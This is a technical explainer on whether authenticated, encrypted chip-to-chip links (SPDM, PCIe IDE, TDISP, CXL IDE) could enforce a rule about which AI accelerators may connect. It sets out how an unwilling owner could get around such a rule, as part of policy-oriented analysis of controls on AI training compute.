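# Authenticated and Encrypted Chip-to-Chip Links as a Way to Enforce Permitted Peers

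## Authentication, encryption and permission on chip-to-chip links

An authenticated and encrypted chip-to-chip link connects two processors and lets each prove its identity and encrypt the data it sends. Recent generations of the links inside AI servers offer both features. Designers added them for privacy, so that a bank renting a machine from a cloud company, for example, could be assured that the company's staff cannot read its data. Researchers have since proposed using them to control which chips can work together. A chip that can identify the specific chip at the other end of a cable could also refuse to work with it unless some authority has approved it. This could keep the owner of ten thousand accelerators from connecting them into one large training machine.

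### What the links connect

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). In a server, accelerators sit beside a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system. PCIe is the standard connection between the CPU and devices such as accelerators, network cards and drives. *Demystifying CXL Memory with Genuine CXL-Ready Systems and Devices* (2023) gives the bandwidth of a sixteen-lane, fifth-generation PCIe connection as about 64 gigabytes per second in one direction.

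CXL runs over the same physical layer as PCIe and adds shared memory. Das Sharma, Blankenship and Berger (2023) explain in *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* that a device cannot keep a working copy of the CPU's memory over plain PCIe. Software has to move whole data structures back and forth and stop both sides from changing them at once. CXL lets the CPU and the device hold copies of each other's memory while the hardware keeps those copies consistent. The first version, released in 2019, served a single machine, and version 3.0 extended this to hundreds of machines in 2022.

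NVLink is Nvidia's own link, and it mainly connects accelerators to one another. GPUs in the same NVLink group can read and write each other's memory, but traffic that leaves the group has to go over PCIe (Denneman, 2026, *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host*). Nvidia lists NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, as 900 gigabytes per second for each Hopper GPU, 1,800 for Blackwell and 3,600 for Rubin. The Rubin figure is more than fourteen times what PCIe 6.0 provides, and it holds between any two of the 72 GPUs in a rack. Engineers call this a scale-up link because it lets many chips work as one machine. Slower "scale-out" networks, InfiniBand or Ethernet, connect the racks.

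Training a large model needs this speed because the model does not fit on one chip. Suppose a layer of the network has to compute y = Wx, where W is a matrix of learned weights and x is the layer's input. Engineers can cut W by columns into W₁ and W₂, and x into x₁ and x₂ to match, so that

y = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂.

One chip computes W₁x₁ and another computes W₂x₂. They must exchange and add their results to get y, which the next layer needs before it can start. This happens at every layer split this way, throughout the run. According to Spheron, a computing vendor, this step often cancels the gain from extra GPUs on PCIe, though its claim about the size of the effect deserves some caution.

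*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls high-bandwidth interconnection essential to frontier training with current techniques. The few developers at the frontier typically train on large numbers of advanced chips, and the report, which grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, gives the example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Without fast links, a warehouse of accelerators would work as many small computers rather than one large one, which is why the links look like a place to apply control.

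### Two chips meet

In this example, a technician has just cabled together two accelerators, A and B. The next steps broadly follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry association DMTF. PCIe link encryption and CXL both build on SPDM, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022).

B holds a private key, a secret number fixed in the chip at manufacture. Anyone can know the matching public key. B can sign a message with the private key, and A can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one.

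A has no earlier record of B's public key, so it needs evidence that the key belongs to a real device. This evidence is a certificate, a short statement signed by the manufacturer that ties the public key to the device. The manufacturer's signing key may also have a certificate, signed by a higher key, and so on up to a root. A stores the root's public key as its trust anchor and checks every signature up to the root.

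A valid certificate chain is still not enough to authenticate B, because certificates are public and an impostor could copy B's. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022) therefore describes a challenge in which A sends a fresh random number and B returns it signed. Only the holder of B's private key can produce that signature, and a response recorded from an earlier exchange fails because it signs a different number. This authenticates B to A. SPDM also optionally lets B challenge A in the same way, which makes the authentication mutual.

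A may also want to know what software B is running. In attestation, B sends A signed measurements, typically short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and A compares them with values known to be good. DMTF acknowledges that the code producing the measurements must already be trustworthy, and that SPDM cannot detect a compromise of that code.

Next the chips need a shared secret so that they can encrypt bulk traffic quickly. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a Diffie-Hellman exchange that does this between a GPU and the driver software on the CPU, and the same method works between two chips. In its classical form, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. A picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p (the remainder after division by p). B picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises the number it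 received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper who sees both transmissions cannot feasibly compute this value. The chips need to sign the exchange, because otherwise an intruder in the middle could run one exchange with A and another with B. The two chips derive session keys from the shared value and discard those keys when the session ends.

Nvidia's GPUs encrypt the data using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. AES-GCM is a method of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and makes any change to it detectable in one operation. For each message, the sender combines the key with a 96-bit initialization vector that never repeats under that key, so the same data sent twice is encrypted differently each time. The sender also computes a tag over the encrypted message. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and rejects the message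 if the two tags differ. Both ends keep their own count of messages, so if an attacker records a message and replays it later, the receiver's count will have advanced and the check will fail.

### Knowing the peer, hiding the traffic, refusing the peer

After that sequence, A knows who B is, and no third party can read their traffic or alter it undetected, but nothing has made A reject B. Whether B is permitted to connect is a separate decision. An online shop, for example, proves its identity to every browser and encrypts every visit, but it serves anyone.

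Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes identity, from authorization, which determines what an identified party may do. Under a requirement for network devices reproduced by STIG Viewer (2017), an online copy of security guidelines, "successful authentication must not automatically give an entity access".

Checking a chip's certificate screens out counterfeits, so it is easy to mistake for checking permission. But if chip A checks only that chip B's certificate leads back to the manufacturer's root, every genuine chip under that root will pass, including a smuggled one. To refuse a genuine chip, A also needs a list of permitted devices or a signed statement that A and B may connect. Whoever holds the private key that signs such statements, called the authorizing key, decides which chips may work together.

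DMTF leaves the decision about whether to accept a peer to the security policy of the device that starts the exchange. In its white paper's examples, the device can generate a warning if a component does not support SPDM, and can either generate a warning or quarantine the component if its root certificate is unfamiliar. A warning alone does not block the component. The challenge is also optional, and vendors define the details of any policy. A link can therefore follow the standard, authenticate its peer and encrypt all traffic without restricting which peers it accepts.

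Encryption still matters for refusing unapproved chips, though less directly. If A checked B's identity once and then sent unprotected data, the owner could let a permitted chip pass the check and then connect a different one in its place. The tag on each message prevents this, because only a device with the session key can produce it. Encryption is also needed to stop an unapproved chip from listening in on the line and using what it heard. O'Gara and colleagues mention a fallback for chips without encryption hardware on their links, in which the chips challenge each other again at random moments, but they expect it to be less secure.

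In December 2025 DMTF added a separate authorization specification to the SPDM family. According to DMTF's *Now Available* (2025), it lets a device verify that a requester has permission to use protected functions. The examples in a DMTF (2025) presentation are management commands, such as installing a certificate or activating new firmware, rather than rules about which accelerators may train a model together. DMTF's *SPDM Authorization 0.8 WIP* (2024), a set of draft slides, also left the definition of policy profiles outside the specification and assumed that someone installs a first credential before authorization can work. The value of this scheme for enforcement depends mostly on who installs that credential.

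### From protecting a tenant to restraining an owner

The larger difficulty is that confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant from the machine's operator. The tenant rents a virtual machine with a GPU attached, and the operator owns the building, the server and the software underneath. The tenant's workload runs in hardware-isolated memory that the operator cannot read. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the goals are to prevent the host from reading or altering the tenant's code and data, and to prevent anyone from extracting them by probing the wiring. On Blackwell GPUs, the protection extends to NVLink traffic between GPUs.

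Here the tenant runs the checks and wants them to work. It asks for an attestation report before sending anything sensitive. If the report is wrong, the tenant doesn't send the data, and the operator gains nothing.

Suppose one company owns both A and B and wants to connect them even though a rule forbids it. There is no tenant to report the connection. The company chooses the firmware version and the settings, and it may also control the list of trusted roots. Reporting a failed check to the company is not enough, because the company has a reason to ignore it. The chip itself has to enforce the check, even when the company configuring it wants the connection to go through.

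A rule about permitted peers also reverses what counts as an attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur place denial of service outside what Nvidia's design defends against. An operator who disconnects a tenant's GPU inconveniences the tenant but exposes no secrets. Under a permitted-peers rule, a failed connection to an unpermitted peer is the intended result, and an attacker tries to make that connection work.

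Physical attacks are also a greater concern when the chips' owner is the party under restriction. Nvidia's design covers basic physical attacks, such as a device inserted into the wiring to record traffic, but excludes sophisticated ones. That limit is defensible for a rented server, because a cloud company caught dismantling its customers' GPUs would lose customers. An owner under restriction does not face that deterrent, and can take chips to a laboratory, spend months on them and ruin a few. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

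They also point out that a few compromised chips may be enough for an attacker. If an owner splits a training run between two supposedly separate clusters, those chips could carry averaged gradients, the corrections that training computes for the model's weights, from one cluster to the other. The remaining chips could stay intact and follow their rule throughout.

The cryptography works equally well in both settings. What has to change is who holds the keys and who controls the settings.

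### Five conditions for enforcement

Suppose an authority has decided which chips may connect. The five conditions below are a way to judge whether a link would hold an unwilling owner to that decision. They were drawn up for this purpose, not taken from any standard, and a link must meet all of them to pass.

1. **Both ends are authenticated.** If A checks B but B never checks A, then B may end up working for a chip that nobody approved. A rule about pairs or groups of chips needs a proven identity at each end.

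2. **An unauthenticated link carries no useful traffic.** Some messages have to pass first, or the chips could not exchange certificates. Training data must not. A link that falls back to ordinary unprotected operation when authentication fails gives the owner a reason to make it fail. Encryption on PCIe is itself an optional capability, as Synopsys, which sells circuit designs for it, describes.

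3. **The owner cannot switch the rule off.** Confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs is a mode that has to be enabled, which suits a customer who wants it. An owner who does not want the rule would leave such a mode off, load older firmware without the check, or add a root of its own to the trusted list. The chip has to block all of these.

4. **The owner cannot obtain the keys.** Anyone who extracts the device identity key from one permitted chip can make another device pass for it. Stolen session keys open a single connection. The authorizing key is the worst loss, because its holder can approve any chip under its authority.

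5. **No other fast path makes the refusal pointless.** Two GPUs that cannot talk over NVLink may still reach each other over PCIe. In the two-processor servers that Denneman describes, data can leave one GPU, pass through its CPU, cross to the second CPU and come down to the other GPU. O'Gara and colleagues expect this detour to cost performance, and they suggest that designers could slow PCIe further as a deterrent. The Fixed Set proposal, which would let a chip communicate at high bandwidth only with a preauthorized group, likewise depends on limiting what goes outside the group. How slow is slow enough has no permanent answer, because researchers keep finding ways to train across weaker connections, and each advance turns a path that was once too slow into a usable one.

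## The PCIe specifications: device identity and link keys

If a rule barred two GPUs from connecting over NVLink, they could still communicate over PCIe, so PCIe's protections matter even to a rule aimed at faster links. Three specifications provide these protections. SPDM establishes which device is at the other end of the link and opens a private channel for management messages. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), from PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, encrypts the packets that carry data. IDE key management (IDE_KM) delivers the keys for that encryption over the private channel.

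### The identity a chip leaves the factory with

A chip that proves its identity with certificates needs its own key pair. DMTF recommends that the chip generate the pair itself if it can. The chip holds a strong random number, called the unique device secret, and derives its keys from it. Because the derivation always gives the same result, the chip can rebuild its private key when needed and never has to reveal it. A chip that cannot do this gets its key from outside equipment, such as a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine for handling keys. Until the key arrives, the chip is in what DMTF calls an open state, and its identity is only as secure as the factory. Someone who copied keys at that stage could later make unapproved chips pass as approved ones.

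The chip also needs a certificate. To get one, it produces a certificate signing request containing its public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The manufacturer's certificate authority checks the request and signs the certificate. DMTF tells manufacturers to make the authority's signing keys inaccessible to the chip, so that a chip cannot certify itself.

The certificate has an optional field for the manufacturer, product and serial number. DMTF suggests that a verifier could compare this field with information from another channel, which would be enough to build a list of permitted chips. The certificate's dates are less useful. DMTF recommends a validity period from 1970 to the end of 9999 because most pairs of devices have no real-time clock. An authority that wanted its approvals to lapse after a year would therefore need a verifier with a trustworthy clock, or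 some other way to make them expire.

On some devices, the device key signs a certificate for a second key, the alias key, which the chip uses when communicating with other devices. An alias key can be tied to the firmware, in which case a firmware update changes it. A list of permitted chips should therefore identify each chip by its device certificate, because a chip listed by its alias key would no longer match its entry after such an update. DMTF warns that an attacker who takes over the part of the chip that issues alias certificates could issue fraudulent ones.

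### Certificate slots

An SPDM device can store up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots. The manufacturer fills slot 0 during production, and that chain is often permanent, although SPDM does not require it to be. NVIDIA's (2026) attestation guide for network devices also puts the certificate chain in slot 0.

Slots 1 to 7 are available to other parties. An administrator can claim ownership of a device by installing a certificate chain that leads to their root, and can then authenticate the device without relying on the manufacturer's certificates. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, the vendor has slot 0, the owner slot 2 and the tenant slot 3.

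Two commands fill these slots. GET_CSR retrieves a certificate signing request from the device, and SET_CERTIFICATE installs the resulting certificate chain. In the CHIPS Alliance example, the party installing the certificate sends a random number with its request so that the device cannot reply with an old signing request. That party then validates the reply, issues a certificate and installs it. The installation takes place inside a secure session, requires authorization, or both.

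In SPDM 1.2, the version that DMTF's white paper describes, the chains in all the slots must end in the same device key. An extra chain is therefore another party's endorsement of the same chip, and anyone who extracts the key benefits from every endorsement. In later versions, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025), a device that supports several signature algorithms can have up to eight slots for each, and version 1.4 adds commands to manage them.

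SPDM requires a "trusted environment" for writing to slot 0, but for slots 1 to 7 it only recommends either a trusted environment or a mutually authenticated session. Vendors decide whether a filled slot can be overwritten or locked. DMTF describes a trusted environment as one where the operator ensures that a bad actor cannot interfere, but under a permitted-peers rule the operator may be the bad actor.

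An authority could still use a spare slot as a permit. It would sign a certificate chain for each approved chip and install it in, say, slot 4. Approved chips would then accept only peers whose slot 4 chain led to the authority's root. An owner could fill the remaining slots with its own certificates, but the other chips would not trust its root. However, SPDM leaves the choice of trust anchors to the verifier's policy, so the owner could defeat the scheme by adding its root to the verifying chip's list of trust anchors.

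Withdrawing a permit is also possible in principle. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared specifications for data-centre hardware, defines "certificate deactivation" as changing the input from which a device derives its identity key. This changes the key pair, so the old certificate no longer matches. The method would not need a clock, but somebody would have to trigger the change inside the chip.

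SPDM has two alternatives to certificates that come closer to a list of permitted peers. In the first, someone installs B's public key directly in A, and also A's in B if the check is mutual. A would then recognise B itself rather than any genuine chip. In a rack of 72 GPUs, each would need to store 71 keys. The second is a pre-shared key, a secret installed in both devices. Knowing it counts as proof of identity. This would be simpler for a group, but if the secret leaked, any device holding it would be admitted. DMTF presents both methods as aids for less capable devices and leaves the installation procedure to vendors. It advises vendors to prevent unauthorized replacement of an installed public key. An enforcement scheme would have to make that protection mandatory.

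### The exchange, message by message

The PCI-SIG specification Component Measurement and Authentication applies SPDM to PCIe devices, with messages passing through a mailbox in the device's registers. When a server starts up, the host normally sends the requests and the accelerator responds. Intel (2023) describes the arrangement in its *TEE-IO Device Guide* for makers of devices that attach to confidential virtual machines. The operator's hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, carries messages to and from the mailbox. A trusted component on the host, which Intel calls the TEE security manager, encrypts and checks them. The operator can therefore block messages but cannot forge the protected ones.

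The requester starts with three requests. GET_VERSION finds an SPDM version that both sides support, GET_CAPABILITIES identifies the device's optional features, and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS selects the cryptography. Most SPDM commands are optional, so the requester has to decide whether the device supports enough of them. For confidential computing, Intel requires a device to support encryption, message authentication and key exchange, and to offer AES-256-GCM for the session.

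Next the host collects certificates. GET_DIGESTS returns a short fingerprint of each chain stored on the device, so a host that already has the chain can skip a slow download. GET_CERTIFICATE fetches the chain itself, and the host checks it up to a trust anchor.

The CHALLENGE request is the signed random-number test described earlier. The host checks the signature with the public key in the lowest certificate of the chain. The signature also shows that the same device answered the earlier messages, so the host would detect an intruder who had altered the list of capabilities to remove encryption.

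DMTF acknowledges that an attacker with physical access may be able to work out a device's private key. The device signs a response to any correctly formed challenge, so the attacker can make it sign repeatedly while measuring its power use or other side effects. An owner under restriction is well placed to try this because it has the chip in its possession. SPDM could have required signed requests, but DMTF judged the extra complexity too high. Signed requests would also not stop an adversary whose own certificate the device trusts.

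A host uses GET_MEASUREMENTS to request fingerprints of a device's firmware and settings. The device may sign them, and the host can refuse to work with a device that does not. Debug mode lets an engineer inspect or change what a chip is doing. DMTF recommends that once someone turns it on, the reported measurement should stay altered until the device resets, even if debug mode is turned off sooner. Otherwise, an owner could turn on debug mode, tamper with the chip, and turn debug mode off before the next check.

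KEY_EXCHANGE then carries out the Diffie-Hellman exchange. The device signs its response, which ties the new shared secret to its identity key. FINISH completes the handshake with a check value that only a party with the shared secret can compute, after which the two sides can exchange encrypted management messages. The signature in the key exchange can replace a separate challenge, and Intel's example sequence omits CHALLENGE. In that sequence, the host fetches the manufacturer's certificate chain from slot 0, runs KEY_EXCHANGE and FINISH, and then collects the remaining certificates and the measurements inside the protected session.

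### Who checks whom

In confidential computing, the security manager or a verifier inside the confidential virtual machine judges the results. According to Intel's *Device Attestation Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2023), the list of trust anchors may come with the virtual machine or the security manager, or the hypervisor may supply it at startup. Intel treats a list from the hypervisor as untrusted, so the host records a measurement of it that becomes part of the evidence about the whole environment. That measurement helps a tenant, but an owner who had supplied a permissive list would learn nothing new from it.

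Intel gives five example policies for accepting a device. The strictest requires all of the device's measurements to match the manufacturer's reference values. The loosest accepts any device whose certificate leads to a root on the list, even if the device has received a new identity. None of the five includes a check that this particular device has permission to join this particular machine, though a verifier could add one.

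In all of this, only the host checks the device. Mutual authentication reverses the roles for part of the exchange, so that the device requests the host's certificate and challenges the host. On connections that do not let a device initiate requests, SPDM has the host check whether the device has one, and the device includes it in its reply.

Intel's guide permits the device to check the host but does not require it. One obstacle is that the host's security manager may be software, and it is hard to give software a certificate and a private key that nobody else can copy. Intel suggests using an attestation report from the host's protected environment instead, or having the host check the device first and the device check the host in a second phase. Two accelerators would not have this problem, since each could have its own device key in hardware.

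In practice, two PCIe accelerators, A and B, usually don't authenticate each other directly. The host checks each one separately. A therefore has no proof of what B is and, unless the host is authenticated too, no proof of which host checked B.

### Programming the link keys

The SPDM session protects management messages, which are small and infrequent. Training data travels in ordinary PCIe packets, which IDE encrypts in hardware with a separate set of keys. An IDE stream is a protected connection between two ports.

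Each stream has three sub-streams: one for writes that need no reply, one for requests that need a reply, and one for the replies. PCIe lets certain kinds of traffic overtake others, so if a single count covered the packets in all three, the sender's and receiver's counts would soon differ. Each sub-stream has its own key for each direction, so a stream has six keys.

In Intel's sequence, the host's security manager supplies these keys. The two devices do not negotiate them between themselves. The manager writes each key into registers on the host's processor and sends the matching key to the device in a KEY_PROG message, inside the SPDM session. Once both ends have their keys, the host sends K_SET_GO messages to activate them and then sets an enable bit at each end. The stream enters its secure state only after these steps.

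When the encryption covers the whole link, the host has to enable it on the device first. If the host enabled its own side first, it would encrypt the instruction that starts encryption on the device, and the device would reject it. For the same reason, an enabled device keeps accepting unencrypted packets until the first encrypted one arrives.

Long-running streams need new keys before their counters run out. The host loads a second key set while the first is still in use, so training can continue during the swap. It first has the receivers at both ends prepare for the new set, then has the transmitters switch to it, because a transmitter that switched early could send packets the receiver could not read. A bit in each packet shows which set applies. A port has ten milliseconds to get ready, and once it receives a packet under the new keys, it must never use the old ones again.

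These keys are tied to the SPDM session that delivered them. A device must reject an attempt to program part of a stream through a different session, and in Intel's scheme the stream becomes insecure if the original session ends. An outsider therefore cannot add a key to a stream that someone else has set up. But a device that has not authenticated the host accepts keys from whoever opened the session first.

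### One link, or a path through a switch

Large servers often place a PCIe switch between the accelerators and the CPU, and IDE has two kinds of stream to deal with this. A link stream protects the connection between two neighbouring ports. With a switch in the middle, the accelerator encrypts its data for the switch, which can read all of the data because it decrypts it before encrypting it again for the next link.

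A selective stream runs between two chosen ports, and the switches along the way forward its packets without decrypting them. Each packet's routing information stays readable so that the switches can direct it. PCIe 6.0 adds an option to encrypt other parts of the header, which reduces what an eavesdropper can learn from traffic patterns. Intel requires devices used with confidential virtual machines to support selective streams.

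The choice of stream affects what a rule about peers could control. On a link stream, accelerator A can at most verify that it is connected to a genuine switch, and the switch could pass A's data to anything. Enforcing a rule that names the accelerator at the far end requires either a selective stream or trusting every switch to apply the rule as well.

Even a selective stream may end at the CPU. Intel describes two ways for devices to exchange data over PCIe without storing it in the host's memory. In the direct method, the two devices share a selective stream. In the indirect method, each device has a stream to the root complex, the part of the CPU where PCIe connections meet. The root complex decrypts data from the first device and encrypts it for the second. According to Intel's guide, the company's confidential-computing platform, TDX Connect, is limited to the indirect method.

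If A sends gradients to B on such a platform, the data is encrypted between A and the CPU and again between the CPU and B, but A and B share no key. Each accelerator's peer is the CPU, so whether they may exchange data depends on the CPU and the software configuring it. The direct method would give A and B a shared stream, but they would still use keys from a third party, the requester software, which would have assessed both accelerators and activated the keys at both ends.

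### Inside a protected packet

A PCIe packet has a header, which gives the type of operation and the destination, and often a payload of data. IDE adds a prefix at the front and an integrity tag at the end. The prefix identifies the stream and sub-stream. Single bits in the prefix indicate which key set the sender used, whether a tag follows, and whether the packet came from inside a protected environment such as a confidential virtual machine.

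IDE uses AES-GCM, the authenticated encryption described earlier. The sender encrypts the payload and computes the tag over the packet, including the parts that stay readable. Someone with access to the link can read the destination address but cannot change it without making the receiver's tag check fail. Each sub-stream has its own packet counter, so deleting or repeating a packet makes the next check fail.

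Separate counters for each sub-stream don't detect reordering between sub-streams. Suppose the host writes new data to an accelerator and then sends a request that depends on it. An attacker might hold back the write and let the request through, and each sub-stream would still look intact. IDE therefore also counts how many writes should have arrived before a given request or reply, and treats a count that goes too high or too low as an error. These ordering rules proved hard to get right, and the vulnerability reports covered later include flaws in them from 2025.

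The prefix and tag take up bandwidth. To save some of it, IDE can use one tag for up to eight packets, but the receiver must then wait until the group is complete before checking it.

When the tag or a counter fails its check, the receiving port records an "IDE Check Failed" error, which Intel classes as fatal, and the stream drops to its insecure state. A packet of a type the stream does not allow has the same effect. Sending a protected packet to a port with no matching stream is a less serious error and does not end the stream. A full reset of the device also ends its streams, and the device must make the old keys unreadable.

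An unapproved chip inserted in the middle of a stream would therefore only shut the stream down. But the insecure state applies only to the stream, and the link can still work without the stream. Host software can switch a stream off, after which both ends go back to exchanging ordinary packets.

### Where the refusal happens

A device can be refused at two points in this sequence. The verifier can reject its certificate or measurements, and the host can decline to program its link keys. In Intel's example, the link can be encrypted before the device's eventual user has approved the device. The hypervisor has the security manager open an SPDM session and set up an encrypted stream, and the confidential virtual machine then examines the certificate and measurements and decides whether to accept the device.

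A rejection at that point stops the virtual machine from entrusting its data to the device, but does not disable the device. Intel's guide allows the device to be given to an ordinary virtual machine instead, where it can exchange unencrypted packets. This suits a cloud company, which would not want to lose a working GPU because one customer rejected its firmware. For an authority trying to keep unapproved chips out of a training cluster, however, it means a rejected chip can keep working.

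PCIe supports the opening section's first condition, that both ends are authenticated, but does not require it. SPDM allows mutual authentication, and a selective stream can connect two accelerators directly. Usually, however, the host authenticates each device but the device does not authenticate the host. A chip maker could close this gap within the existing standards by requiring its accelerators to authenticate whoever programs their keys. To enforce a rule about which accelerators may connect to each other, the accelerators would also have to authenticate each other or trust a CPU that had authenticated both.

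PCIe fails the second condition, that an unauthenticated link carries no useful traffic, because IDE is an addition to a link that already works without it. Under Intel's rules for sending a packet, the port looks for a selective stream that matches the packet's destination, then for a default selective stream, then for a link stream. If it finds none, it sends the packet unencrypted. An owner who wants to connect an unapproved accelerator can therefore leave IDE off, without having to break the encryption or forge a certificate.

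SPDM would allow a stricter chip. DMTF notes that a device may refuse certain commands outside a protected session, and that a requester may decline to communicate with a class of component that does not support authenticated encryption. A manufacturer could extend this to training data by building an accelerator that drops all unencrypted memory traffic, accepts link keys only from a party with an approved certificate, and keeps its list of trust anchors where the owner cannot edit it. Such a chip would not work in a server whose CPU lacked IDE, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep the unencrypted fallback. TDISP, the protocol that attaches devices to confidential virtual machines, already makes a device reject unprotected access to some of its memory, but only while a confidential virtual machine is using it.

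## The TDISP, CXL and UALink specifications: who may join

TDISP governs how a device joins a confidential virtual machine and lets the virtual machine refuse it. It is PCI-SIG's optional extension to PCIe and applies equally to CXL devices, as Solomon (2023) explains in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*. CXL also has its own encryption for memory traffic, and UALink, a newer link between accelerators, has a security feature called UALinkSec. A permitted-peers rule would need at least one of these specifications to let an accelerator reject another.

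### How a device joins a confidential virtual machine

One accelerator can serve several customers at once, so TDISP works with device interfaces. An interface may be a whole device or a part of one that appears to software as a separate device. A virtual machine can use several interfaces, but virtual machines may not share an interface.

The operator's hypervisor assigns the interfaces. The security manager enforces the rules on the host, and a counterpart enforces them inside the device. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), a set of proposed changes to Linux, describes the host's security manager on Intel's servers as secure firmware called the TDX module. The virtual machine has to trust this module because the module gives it the device's certificate and measurements.

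Suppose a bank wants its confidential virtual machine to use a cloud company's GPU. The host has already opened an SPDM session with the GPU and encrypted the link. What remains is to move the interface through the states that Makhija (2025) lists in *Verification of PCIe's TDISP for Device Interface Security*:

- **Unlocked** is the default. The hypervisor can change the interface's settings, and data has no TDISP protection.
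- **Locked** follows a lock request. The settings are now frozen, and the request can include conditions, such as a ban on firmware updates.
- **Running** follows a start request. The virtual machine and the interface can now exchange protected data.
- **Error** indicates a security breach or a fault.

A stop request returns the interface to the unlocked state. Either the virtual machine or the hypervisor can initiate the stop, so the operator can always take the GPU away. TDISP allows this because it does not try to prevent denial of service.

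The settings are locked before the bank decides. Otherwise, the operator could show the bank a safe configuration and substitute another one after the bank had approved it.

While the interface is locked, the security manager can request an interface report, in which the device describes how the interface is configured. The device sends the report inside the SPDM session so that the hypervisor cannot alter it. The bank needs this report as well as the certificate and measurements, because a genuine GPU with correct firmware could still be unsafe if the hypervisor had configured it badly.

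Intel requires TDISP messages and link keys to use the same SPDM session. This ties the interface the bank examines to the device that holds the keys. Intel also requires the device to handle memory addresses at least as wide as the host's. Otherwise, the device could confuse two addresses that differ only in the bits it ignores.

The virtual machine then accepts or rejects the GPU under its own policy. If it accepts the GPU, the hypervisor sets up the GPU's access to the virtual machine's memory, the virtual machine approves that setup, and the interface starts running. The bank is trusting the security manager for the whole device even if it accepts only one slice of a GPU.

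### What a rejected device loses

A rejected interface never reaches the running state for that virtual machine, so it cannot read or write the virtual machine's protected memory. The operator can still return the interface to the unlocked state and assign it to an ordinary virtual machine.

The device joins a virtual machine, not a group of accelerators. A company that owns all the hardware can write a virtual machine policy that accepts every device, or not use confidential virtual machines.

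Two optional features could bring TDISP closer to a rule about peers. In one, the host's security manager, rather than either device, sends a message that binds an interface to a direct encrypted stream between two devices. The other lets the device authenticate the virtual machine, as well as the reverse.

A manufacturer could build on that second feature by making an accelerator that starts only after the virtual machine presents a permit. But the owner would then leave the accelerator unlocked and use it without TDISP. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to restrict what the accelerator does in the unlocked state, which TDISP does not require.

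### Encryption for CXL's cache and memory traffic

A CXL link carries up to three kinds of traffic. CXL.io behaves like PCIe and uses the PCIe form of IDE. CXL.cache lets a device keep copies of the CPU's memory, and CXL.mem lets the CPU use memory on the device. CXL 2.0 introduced a separate form of IDE for cache and memory traffic. The CXL Consortium (2025) dates version 2.0 to November 2020 and version 4.0, the most recent, to November 2025. Version 4.0 doubles the data rate and remains compatible with earlier versions (Benavides and Wagh, 2025, *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 4.0*).

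One threat that CXL's encryption addresses is the replacement of a trusted device with an untrusted one (Makaram and Harriman, 2021, *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*). As with PCIe, host software opens an SPDM session and programs the keys (GVL, *Threat Mitigation in CXL*).

CXL sends cache and memory traffic in small fixed-size units called flits. To save bandwidth, the sender computes one integrity tag for each group of flits. A switch may need to send flits from the same group to different places, which would separate them from their shared tag. CXL therefore has no equivalent of PCIe's selective streams for this traffic, and every switch has to be trusted, as on a PCIe link stream.

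### Checking data before or after its release

CXL offers two ways to handle the delay between receiving a flit and checking its tag. In containment mode, the receiver holds the data until the tag arrives and passes the check. In skid mode, it releases the data for use immediately and checks the tag later. Skid mode adds almost no delay, which matters for memory traffic.

Makaram and Harriman give the group size in CXL 2.0 as 5 flits for containment mode and 128 for skid mode. At 68 bytes per flit, a containment group is 340 bytes and a skid group is about 8.7 kilobytes. The tag can arrive up to six flits after its group ends, so in skid mode a device may act on slightly more than one group before it detects a problem. CXL 3.0 uses different group sizes for its larger flits.

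Only containment mode can stop data from an unauthorized peer before the receiver uses it. In skid mode, a chip without the key could send flits that the receiver would decrypt into noise and briefly treat as real. An intruder on the wire who knew what a flit contained could also change a chosen part of it, such as an address, and the receiver might act on the change before the tag check failed. This is possible because AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it bit by bit with a key-dependent stream, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one.

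In *Questions from the "Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption" Webinar*, Makaram and Harriman agreed that skid mode adds this risk and that designers have to weigh it against the benefits.

The choice of mode does not matter much for a limit on training. After a failed check, the receiver drops all further protected traffic until the link resets, and the few kilobytes of noise that might get through first would not let two chips share a training run. A single forged write could still do harm if it reached a sensitive setting, so a design meant to resist its owner should use containment mode. Both modes check only whether the sender has the key, so data from an unapproved chip will pass in either mode if host software has given that chip the key.

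Encryption is also optional for CXL.io and, separately, for cache and memory traffic. Makaram and Harriman leave it to the device and the host to enforce a suitable policy. A device that needs encryption should confirm that encryption is running before entering a secure mode, and should leave that mode if encryption stops.

For a permitted-peers rule, that policy would have to cover every link on the device. A memory device connected directly to several hosts can encrypt some of those links and leave others open, and it has to accept or reject the mixture. Engineers also sometimes need test equipment to read encrypted traffic so they can find faults. Makaram and Harriman mention prearranged debugging keys or a way to share the live key with the equipment, but a restricted owner could misuse either one.

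### Trusted memory on CXL

CXL 3.1 added the TEE Security Protocol (TSP) in November 2023. TSP lets a confidential virtual machine use memory on a separate CXL device, such as a card that holds extra memory for a server, as Das Sharma and Wagh (2023) describe in *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 3.1*. The device comes inside the virtual machine's trust boundary after authentication and attestation.

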